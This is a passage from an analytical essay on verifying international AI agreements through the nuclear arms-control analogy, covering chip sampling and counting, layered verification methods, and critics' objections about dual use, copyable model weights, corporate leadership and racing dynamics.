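Inspectors could not examine every chip in a large data centre, and random sampling means that they would not need to. Suppose that a share *f* of the chips on an operator's list are false, because someone has removed them, swapped them or tampered with them. A single random check misses the problem with probability 1 − *f*. If the checks are independent, the probability that *n* of them find at least one false chip is

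1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*

As an illustration, if *f* is 1 per cent, about 230 checks give inspectors a 90 per cent chance of catching the operator. This number is about the same for ten thousand chips or a million, because the chance of detection depends on the share of chips falsified. If the operator falsifies one chip in a thousand, inspectors need about 2,300 checks for the same chance.

Baker uses this reasoning to estimate costs. He assumes a world with 2.5 billion relevant chips, far more than existed when he wrote, and a violation that needs between 10,000 and 100,000 of them for a year. Inspectors would then have to examine between 58,000 and 580,000 chips a year for a 90 per cent chance of detection. For comparison, the IAEA checks about 140,000 items and 25,000 seals a year, by his estimate. He also compares the roughly 2,900 inspections the IAEA carried out each year in 2019 and 2020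 with the number of large data centres in the world, which estimates at the time put at between 100 and 1,000. Baker warns that these calculations are extremely rough. They suggest that chip inspections would not be absurdly expensive, but they leave out the cost of developing and running the special chips.

Sampling cannot find an undeclared site, because inspectors draw the sample from the operator's own list. Iraq could have passed any number of checks on its declared material while it worked on a bomb nearby. To close this gap, Baker proposes counting chips from the factory onward. Only a few companies make the most advanced chips, and each reported fewer than 20 modern plants. Meters on the machines would record output, monitors at the gates would look for undeclared shipments, and inspectors would track each chip until its owner destroyed it. This is a good plan for new chips, but it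 would miss any that someone bought and hid before the counting started.

An AI treaty would need intelligence agencies to help find undeclared facilities. Baker examined the four states where the IAEA investigated nuclear facilities that turned out to be undeclared. In Syria, North Korea and Iran, the agency acted mainly on tips from national intelligence, and in Iraq it had special powers after the Gulf War. Its routine procedures did not provide the main lead in any of the four.

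### Three inspections or seven

Baker's definition of "manageable" sets a low bar. One success is enough to clear it, however many other negotiations the same difficulty has wrecked.

Secrecy helped prevent a full nuclear test ban, and Washington and Moscow settled for a narrower one in 1963. Instruments could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake. On-site inspections would reduce the doubt, but more of them would also give spies more opportunities. Early that year the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered three inspections a year and Washington wanted seven, and they never agreed on a number. Daley (2026) points out in *Proving the Negative* that neither figure came from a seismologist. Each government had made a political judgement about how much doubt it could accept.

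The Soviet Union also refused inspections under SALT I, again for fear of espionage, but in 1987 it accepted far more intrusive ones under the INF Treaty. The obstacle remained, since Soviet missiles were no less secret by then, but Mikhail Gorbachev was in charge. Better inspection technology was not the main reason for the change. Premise 3 holds if it means only that states have sometimes overcome such obstacles, but it does not establish how often they would.

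Daley draws on the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman to explain why agreement is hard. A state needs to see enough of its rival's activities to judge whether it is complying, but the same access can expose weaknesses that an enemy could exploit in a later crisis or war. Sometimes no level of access both reassures one side and is safe for the other. The problem is worst when permitted and forbidden work go on in the same building and a state cannot check from afar. A large cluster of chips fits that description fairly well, since it may serve commercial customers, intelligence analysts and the military at once.

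Baker's answer would be the warhead cover, which lets a state reveal one fact and hide the rest. Daley thinks this may not be enough, because easing one verification problem can make another worse. Suppose a data centre reports only that each training run was within the limit. The timing of the reports may still show how often a laboratory runs experiments. A rival with good AI tools could combine the reports with satellite images and data on power use and hiring, and could keep all of it until it has better tools. The inspected state fears this and releases less, which leaves more doubt about whether it is complying. Opponents of the treaty at home then use the doubt to demand tougher inspections, which increase the fear of spying.

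This is a real gap in Baker's argument, which shows that each obstacle could shrink on its own, though they might not all shrink together. But Daley reasons from how the problems fit together and gives no case in which better monitoring made a treaty harder to reach. One of his examples suggests the opposite. An international group of scientists spent two decades developing and testing methods later used in the verification system of the 1996 test-ban treaty, starting long before governments were ready to sign. Daley wants similar joint tests for AI, in much shorter cycles, to find out what each monitoring method can detect and what information it leaks.

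Nuclear history supports Baker's case most strongly on the third obstacle, missing precedent. IAEA safeguards at first covered only research reactors, then all of a state's declared facilities, and began to reach undeclared ones after Iraq's secret nuclear program was discovered. Inspections of medium-range missiles came before inspections of long-range ones. States could approve some new inspection techniques by majority vote, while the Additional Protocol needed ratification country by country and spread much more slowly. This difference is a good argument for writing flexible powers into the first agreement. Researchers at Uppsala University reach a compatible view from their treaty data. They think stricter rules for more capable AI are most feasible if they add checks without making each one more intrusive.

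However, some states may refuse even a modest verification system if its powers are flexible, because they expect it to grow. The biggest extension of nuclear safeguards also took a near-disaster, when the Gulf War exposed Iraq's secret weapons program before it had produced a bomb.

### Six layers instead of one

Two years later Baker returned to the problem with a larger team. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, no longer rely mainly on mechanisms inside the chips. They describe six layers of verification, each of which could in principle establish compliance by itself:

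| Layer | What it would do | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Security features in chips | Log traces of what the chips compute | Untrusted suppliers; unsolved technical problems |
| Network taps | Intercept data passing between chips and compare it with declared work | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Analogue sensors | Measure power use, for example, to check that declared work accounts for all the computing | Probably needs separate trusted computers for the analysis |
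| Whistleblower programmes | Give staff a protected way to report violations | Depends on how many people know, and how loyal they are |
| Interviews with staff | Look for inconsistent accounts | People may lie successfully |
| National intelligence | Spy on people, networks and signals | Hard for third parties to verify |

The new plan fixes two weaknesses of the old one. Operators could fit some versions of the taps and sensors to chips they already own, so a treaty would not have to wait for new chips to replace them. And the layers that depend on people need little new technology, so Baker's early, incomplete system could start with them. The plan covers the mass deployment of AI models as well as their training.

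The six layers are not fully independent. A government that frightens its engineers into silence weakens both the whistleblower programme and the interviews, and probably makes spying harder too. Three independent layers that each had a 50% chance of missing a violation would all miss it one time in eight. If the same intimidation defeats all three, the chance could be as high as one in two.

Baker and colleagues say determined states will probably be able to get around the chip features, taps and sensors until research makes substantial progress. Nobody has yet shown how to use the data passing between a cluster's chips to confirm that the cluster did only the work its owner declared. Engineers also have to design tamper-proof server enclosures, and chipmakers have to build the security features into their leading products. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, has called for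 a consortium of government and industry to set up test sites and build a fully verifiable data centre.

There may be little time to put verification in place. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rated 20 hardware mechanisms and found that the ones a treaty most needs are the least mature. Meters on chips that count computations would take between 18 months and four years to develop, and about four more years to spread widely enough. Baker's plan for counting chips at the factory depends on advanced chipmaking being concentrated in a few companies, and Ansari expects that concentration to last roughly as long as the meters would take to develop and spread.

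## Does the comparison fit? Critics and replies

Baker's plan assumes that AI, like nuclear technology, needs a physical ingredient that inspectors can count. Critics of the nuclear analogy question how much follows from this similarity. They usually object to the proposed "IAEA for AI", an international agency modelled on the nuclear inspectorate. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, have all argued for some version of it.

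### One technology, many uses

A general-purpose technology, such as electricity, has uses across the whole economy. Horowitz and Kahn (2025) argue in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* that AI is one and nuclear technology is not. Nuclear power supplies less than a tenth of the world's energy, and weapons are still the most important use of fission.

Klyman and Piliero (2024) argue in *AI and the A-bomb* that peaceful and military uses are harder to tell apart in AI than in nuclear technology. A country can run power reactors without enriching uranium to bomb grade or extracting plutonium from spent fuel, so either activity is grounds for suspicion. AI has no comparable warning sign. A system that helps chemists find new drugs could also help a terrorist make a neurotoxin. If they are right, an agency cannot certify an AI model as "peaceful" the way the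 IAEA certifies nuclear material, and a treaty banning "military AI" as such would be unworkable.

The line between civilian and military nuclear technology is less sharp than this account suggests, though. France extracts plutonium from the spent fuel of its power stations, and the centrifuges that make reactor fuel can also make bomb material, which is why Iran's enrichment plants caused so much trouble. Enrichment is a continuous scale. Natural uranium contains about 0.7 per cent of the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, most reactor fuel 3 to 5 per cent, and weapons-grade uranium about 90 per cent. The 3.67 per cent limit in the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran was a negotiated number, and an AI treaty could likewise set a limit on the computation used in a training run. But the AI limit would need regular revision, because better algorithms let developers do more with the same computation,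 whereas the enrichment needed for a bomb stays the same.

In 2024, Alan Hickey replied to the general-purpose objection by citing the INF Treaty. He argued that states can agree on red lines and restrict particular weapon platforms even if the AI models inside them have many other uses. The treaty's ban covered both conventional and nuclear missiles, without trying to separate peaceful from military rocketry, so inspectors did not have to determine which kind of warhead a missile carried. They did have to tell permitted missiles from banned ones, because the factory at Votkinsk made a permitted missile with a stage that looked much like part of a banned one. For about two decades, first under the INF Treaty and then under START I, American inspectors could X-ray containers big enough to hide a banned missile. *If you can't trust, then verify* cites those X-rays as a precedent for letting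 states use their computers for some purposes and not others.

Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe's 2023 work on dual-use technology can help test how far the nuclear precedent applies to AI. They classify technologies by how easily an outsider can tell military from civilian use, and by how deeply the technology is built into the economy and the armed forces. Agreement is least likely where the uses are hard to tell apart and inspections would also expose secrets unrelated to the treaty.

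INF missiles had no civilian use, and inspectors could watch a factory gate without seeing much of the Soviet economy. A large cluster of AI chips has many civilian uses, and inspecting it could reveal a lot about them. Hickey's precedent is therefore much stronger support for limits on AI-enabled weapons, such as a ban on AI control of a certain class of missile, than for limits on the models themselves.

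Cryptography might reduce the second problem. An article in Lawfare describes methods that would let one state run an agreed program on its private data and prove the result to another state without revealing the data. Inspectors could then check more while seeing less of the private data, but they could not tell from the proof whether the state had left some data out.

### Chips, uranium and files

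Horowitz and Kahn's second argument is about excludability, which is how far someone who controls a resource can keep others from getting it. They describe the nuclear non-proliferation regime as essentially an export cartel that gives some countries material for energy and denies it to others who want weapons. A cartel works only if outsiders cannot get the material elsewhere. Horowitz and Kahn say AI has no equivalent of plutonium or enriched uranium.

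The usual reply is that compute, the processing power used to train and run AI models, comes from physical chips. Klyman and Piliero accept this as the one fortunate similarity, and they say the United States and China have more than two-thirds of the world's compute. A 2024 study of compute governance by Girish Sastry and co-authors gives four reasons chips are a promising point of control: outsiders can detect large quantities of them, suppliers can withhold them, regulators can count them, and very few companies can make the best ones. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, dominates production of the most advanced chips and depends on machines from one Dutch company, ASML.

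The comparison gets clearer once trained models have a column of their own:

| | Enriched uranium | Advanced AI chips | Weights of a trained model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who can make it | A small number of states | A handful of companies | Any developer with enough chips and skill |
| Can a holder copy it? | No | No | Yes, at almost no cost |
| What gives it away | Radiation, and particles that inspectors can swab | Nothing from a single chip; a large cluster draws a lot of power | Nothing |
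| How long it stays useful | Practically for ever | Some years, until better chips replace it | Indefinitely, though newer models overtake it |

Model weights are the numbers that a model learns in training, and anyone with a copy of the file can run the model on suitable hardware. Nuclear weapons can't be copied this way. Klyman and Piliero point out that once a developer has released the weights, very little can stop them from spreading, and a user can cheaply remove the safety training by training the model a little further. They add that models one generation behind the best are already free to download. The lessons of nuclear disarmament therefore don't apply to model weights. Inspectors who watched the Soviet Union destroy a missile knew that it had one fewer, but watching a state delete a file wouldn't show that it had given up the model, because it could have kept a copy.

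Horowitz and Kahn also doubt that chips will remain a good point of control. Smugglers have reportedly moved advanced Nvidia chips into China on a large scale. Chinese companies may learn to make their own, and export controls give them a strong reason to try. More efficient algorithms could reduce the number of chips a developer needs. If free models are good enough for most military and criminal purposes, governments will also have less need to stockpile chips.

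These are good reasons to expect leaks, but nuclear controls leaked too. The Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan sold centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. Horowitz and Kahn also overstate the difference when they describe nuclear raw materials as geographically concentrated. Uranium ore is fairly common, but few countries could enrich it, because enrichment, like chipmaking, takes machinery and expertise. Nuclear controls delayed the spread of weapons by decades in most places, and Horowitz and Kahn grant that chip controls cause delay as well. The length of that delay is uncertain and depends on the aim. Delaying a rival's largest training runs requires control of tens of thousands of chips, while keeping a criminal group from running a released model would require stopping it from getting even a few.

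Some researchers propose deliberately creating a cartel for chips. Cullen O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace" proposal, which Hatz reviews, is named after President Eisenhower's 1953 "Atoms for Peace" programme. Member states would regulate their own most advanced AI, share the benefits widely, and together withhold chips and other essential inputs from states that don't join. The proposal explains why a country without advanced AI would accept inspections, which most plans for an "IAEA for AI" do not. It would also divide the world into suppliers and customers, a long-standing complaint about the nuclear regime.

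### Companies in charge, and no Hiroshima

Governments built and owned the bomb, but companies lead in AI. Klyman and Piliero count 51 notable machine-learning models from firms around the world in 2023 and two from governments. The historian Adam Tooze, in Caixin's *不，人工智能竞赛不是当代的“曼哈顿计划”* (2026) ("No, the AI Race Is Not Today's Manhattan Project"), considers it really unprecedented that a technology with enormous geopolitical effects grew out of the business of search engines and advertising. Participants at the Federation of American Scientists' roundtable in February 2026 said that private leadership limits how much Washington and international agencies can steer AI research, and they doubted that the IAEA's model applies.

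Private ownership is less of an obstacle to inspection than this suggests. The Utah plant that Soviet inspectors monitored under the INF Treaty belonged to a private company, Hercules, and the IAEA inspects many reactors run by private utilities. In each case, a government signs the treaty and requires its companies to admit inspectors. Klyman and Piliero themselves recommend the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 as a model because it makes states responsible for what their companies do in space. The larger difference is bargaining power. Hercules made missile motors for the government, while an AI company makes its money from the activity that a treaty would limit and can lobby to keep the treaty weak.

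Critics also point out that AI has not caused a catastrophe comparable to Hiroshima. The roundtable's participants said the catastrophic effects of nuclear weapons are certain and fairly well understood, while those of AI are uncertain and spread across many civilian and military settings. Governments that disagree about how dangerous AI is will find it hard to settle on what to do about it.

The events of 2026 have narrowed this gap. In April Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that it said was better than all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws, and restricted its release. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* (2026), this and other developments make earlier scenarios look "considerably less hypothetical". But a government can play down a frightening capability more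 easily than a destroyed city, or decide that it needs such a model of its own.

Hiroshima did not produce a treaty either. The Baruch Plan failed within eighteen months, and the first agreement to limit nuclear testing took eighteen years. Public pressure for that agreement owed a lot to a smaller disaster. In March 1954 fallout from an American test in the Pacific poisoned the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, and one man died. Within weeks the Indian prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, called for a halt to testing. The Limited Test Ban Treaty followed nine years later, after the Cuban missile crisis had frightened the American and Soviet governments. So a catastrophe smaller than Hiroshima may be enough to alarm governments into acting on AI, but nuclear history gives little reason to expect them to act quickly.

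### A lead that might be decisive

By the late 1960s the United States and the Soviet Union could each destroy the other even after suffering a first strike. Extra warheads added little, so both could accept a limit on them without giving up much. Klyman and Piliero list AI among technologies whose advantages "don't plateau". Horowitz and Kahn similarly argue that a crude nuclear weapon transforms a country's position at once, while the value of AI rises gradually with its performance. On either view, a state that accepts a limit on AI gives up something useful. Horowitz and Kahn also consider it possible, but unproven, that AI far surpassing human abilities would give its first owner a lasting advantage. If so, the leading state might see no reason to accept a limit.

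Boudreaux and co-authors at RAND trace the NPT to the superpowers' vulnerability to each other. They think a broad agreement on AI is unlikely until the major powers share an idea of "AI stability" and see a benefit in mutual restraint.

The dates fit their account of the NPT, since the Soviet long-range missile force grew rapidly in the years before the treaty opened for signature in 1968, but they also fit other explanations. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argued in 2015 that the superpowers colluded to keep the bomb from everyone else, each putting pressure on its own allies. Moscow particularly wanted to keep it from West Germany, and the talks moved faster once Washington had given up its plan for a NATO nuclear fleet with multinational crews. Mutual vulnerability may have helped without being the deciding factor. It was not a condition of every nuclear limit, since the United States still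 had several times as many long-range weapons as the Soviet Union when the two sides signed the test ban in 1963.

There is also some evidence that a lead is not decisive. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* mentions the American nuclear monopoly among the episodes people consult for lessons about superintelligence. The monopoly lasted four years, during which the Soviet Union blockaded West Berlin and went on building its own bomb. This is only mildly reassuring, because the United States had few bombs at the time, and a superintelligent system might be useful every day, not only in a war.

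Hendrycks and colleagues' concept of "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction" suggests a different reply, that rivals who can sabotage each other's data centres are already vulnerable. This kind of deterrence works only if each side can detect the other's project in time and stop it without starting a war.

A leading state can cooperate in some ways without giving up its lead. The United States shared with the Soviet Union its knowledge of permissive action links, coded locks that prevent unauthorised use of a nuclear weapon. Klyman and Piliero want a similar safety technology for AI, one that each state would be glad to see its rival use. Jeffrey Ding's 2024 study of nuclear safety cooperation, also in Hatz's review, suggests starting with simple devices. More complex ones require close technical work and a high degree of trust, because each side may expose secrets by explaining them.

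### Does the analogy push governments into a race?

An analogy can also do damage by influencing policy, whatever its merits. In *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, Gibbons (2026) argues that nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy, and that the government needs space and time to deal with the threats from advanced AI. Gibbons cites a commission that advises Congress on China, which in 2024 recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race for advanced AI, and the Secretary of Energy, who later called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2". Tooze thinks the comparison creates both urgency and reassurance, and so gives a sanitized picture of the danger. *Today's AI Threat*, from Stanford's Center for International Security and Cooperation (CISAC), warns that equating AI with nuclear attack could revive the all-or-nothing thinking that made the arms race so dangerous.

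Gibbons does find one use for the analogy. An American president can order a nuclear launch alone, and the head of an AI company can likewise decide alone to release a model that may harm millions of people. The harm from a model comes later, though, through the people who misuse it. On this difference, she quotes a 2026 *Foreign Affairs* essay by Christopher David LaRoche and Ankit Panda, who see nothing in the nuclear world comparable to the public release of a powerful capability that anyone can use and improve. In the podcast episode *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy*, LaRoche and Panda (2026) argue that governing AI at home is harder and more urgent than building international frameworks, and that the same is true of nuclear weapons.

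It is hard to tell whether the analogy shapes policy or only helps to present it. Officials who already want to beat China would find "Manhattan Project" a convenient name for their plans. A close study of the nuclear race offers more useful lessons than the slogan, including arguments against racing, though these lessons are less likely to appear in speeches. American scientists hurried to build the bomb for fear of a German one, but Germany had given up on a wartime bomb by 1942. In the late 1950s the United States expanded its missile programme to close a "missile gap", but in 1961 satellite photographs helped show that the Soviet Union had only a handful of intercontinental missiles. Hatz reports that Zaidi and Dafoe think secrecy can badly damage a government's own deliberations and the trust that cooperation needs.

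### Where the critics still find a use for it

Hatz's general answer to the critics is that a difference can itself be the lesson. This defends research on the analogy but concedes most of what Horowitz and Kahn say about policy. Panda himself offers a more practical reply with James McKeon in *Trust, but P(verify)* (2026). They call the analogy "troubled" but still think verification is one of the areas where it offers useful guidance.

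Critics complain that AI researchers often confuse two kinds of verification. The IAEA inspects a state's civilian nuclear programme to establish that it is civilian. In arms control treaties, governments agree on a limit and a way for each to check that the other observes it. The Stimson Center describes the IAEA's approach as "never trust, just verify" and the superpowers' as "trust but verify".

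The distinction matters for AI because IAEA safeguards and bilateral arms control treaties address different problems. If the worry is that a country with a civilian AI industry will secretly train a dangerous model, the IAEA is the closer precedent, and inspectors would need broad access to that country's data centres. If the United States and China want to cap their own largest training runs, they could copy the INF Treaty or START I and would need no international agency. An "IAEA for AI" would be an odd choice for verifying those caps, since the IAEA has never policed the arsenals of the nuclear powers.

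Panda and McKeon advise people who design such checks to avoid planning only for the worst case and to take tedious questions of definition seriously. SALT I shows why definitions matter. The two sides never agreed on what counted as a "heavy" missile, and Washington announced its own definition. The Soviet Union then deployed a missile that was heavy by the American definition but broke no rule in the treaty.

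They also advise doing the technical work before a political opening appears, bringing in technical advisers, and setting up an exchange between verification experts. The nuclear precedent is encouraging. A 1974 treaty capped underground tests at 150 kilotons, but the United States did not ratify it for years, partly because it doubted it could measure Soviet explosions accurately enough. In 1988 each country let the other's scientists measure a nuclear explosion at its test site. New verification rules followed, and the treaty came into force in 1990.

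How much such preparation can achieve depends on what held agreements back. Panda and McKeon say the main obstacles to nuclear verification have been political, but the Center for Humane Technology's *We Need AI Treaties* claims that non-proliferation happened "largely because of technology", since rivals could not agree until they had the means to check. The Soviet Union's acceptance of inspections under Gorbachev supports Panda and McKeon's view, but technology also affected what the two sides could agree on. SALT I, for instance, limited launchers and not warheads because satellites can count silos but cannot see inside a missile.

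### Copying the IAEA or borrowing something smaller

An "IAEA for AI" that kept track of models would fail because models can be copied and have many uses. IAEA safeguards check a state's nuclear material against its records, so diverted plutonium shows up as a shortfall. Copying a model leaves the original in place, so nothing goes missing. And because the same model can serve peaceful and harmful purposes, finding it where its owner said it would be proves little about how the owner uses it.

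An agency that tracked chips would avoid the copying problem but would still have to find out what the chips were computing. That is a reason to borrow individual tools from the IAEA rather than reproduce the whole institution. Krawec's *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* examines the IAEA's mechanisms one by one. Horowitz and Kahn would rather build on standards bodies such as the International Civil Aviation Organization. These are better models for the everyday safety of widely available AI, but they were not designed to restrain two rivals who each want to be first.

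The same two objections weaken narrower lessons less. They rule out verified disarmament of models and make Baker's secrecy problem worse, but governments could still count chips or restrict particular weapons. Company leadership and the lack of a shared shock have less effect on which methods would work than on when governments might act and how strong a treaty they would accept. The charge that the analogy encourages racing is a reason to use it carefully, but does not show that any particular lesson is false.

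The most far-reaching objection is that one state might gain a decisive lead in AI. Better verification reassures a state that wants a limit and fears being cheated, but it would not persuade a state that expects to win, and norms of the kind Maas describes are unlikely to either. If the objection is right, modest limits on advanced AI would fail along with ambitious ones. It depends on a forecast about AI that nuclear history cannot confirm, but a government could refuse a treaty because it believes the forecast, even if it is wrong.
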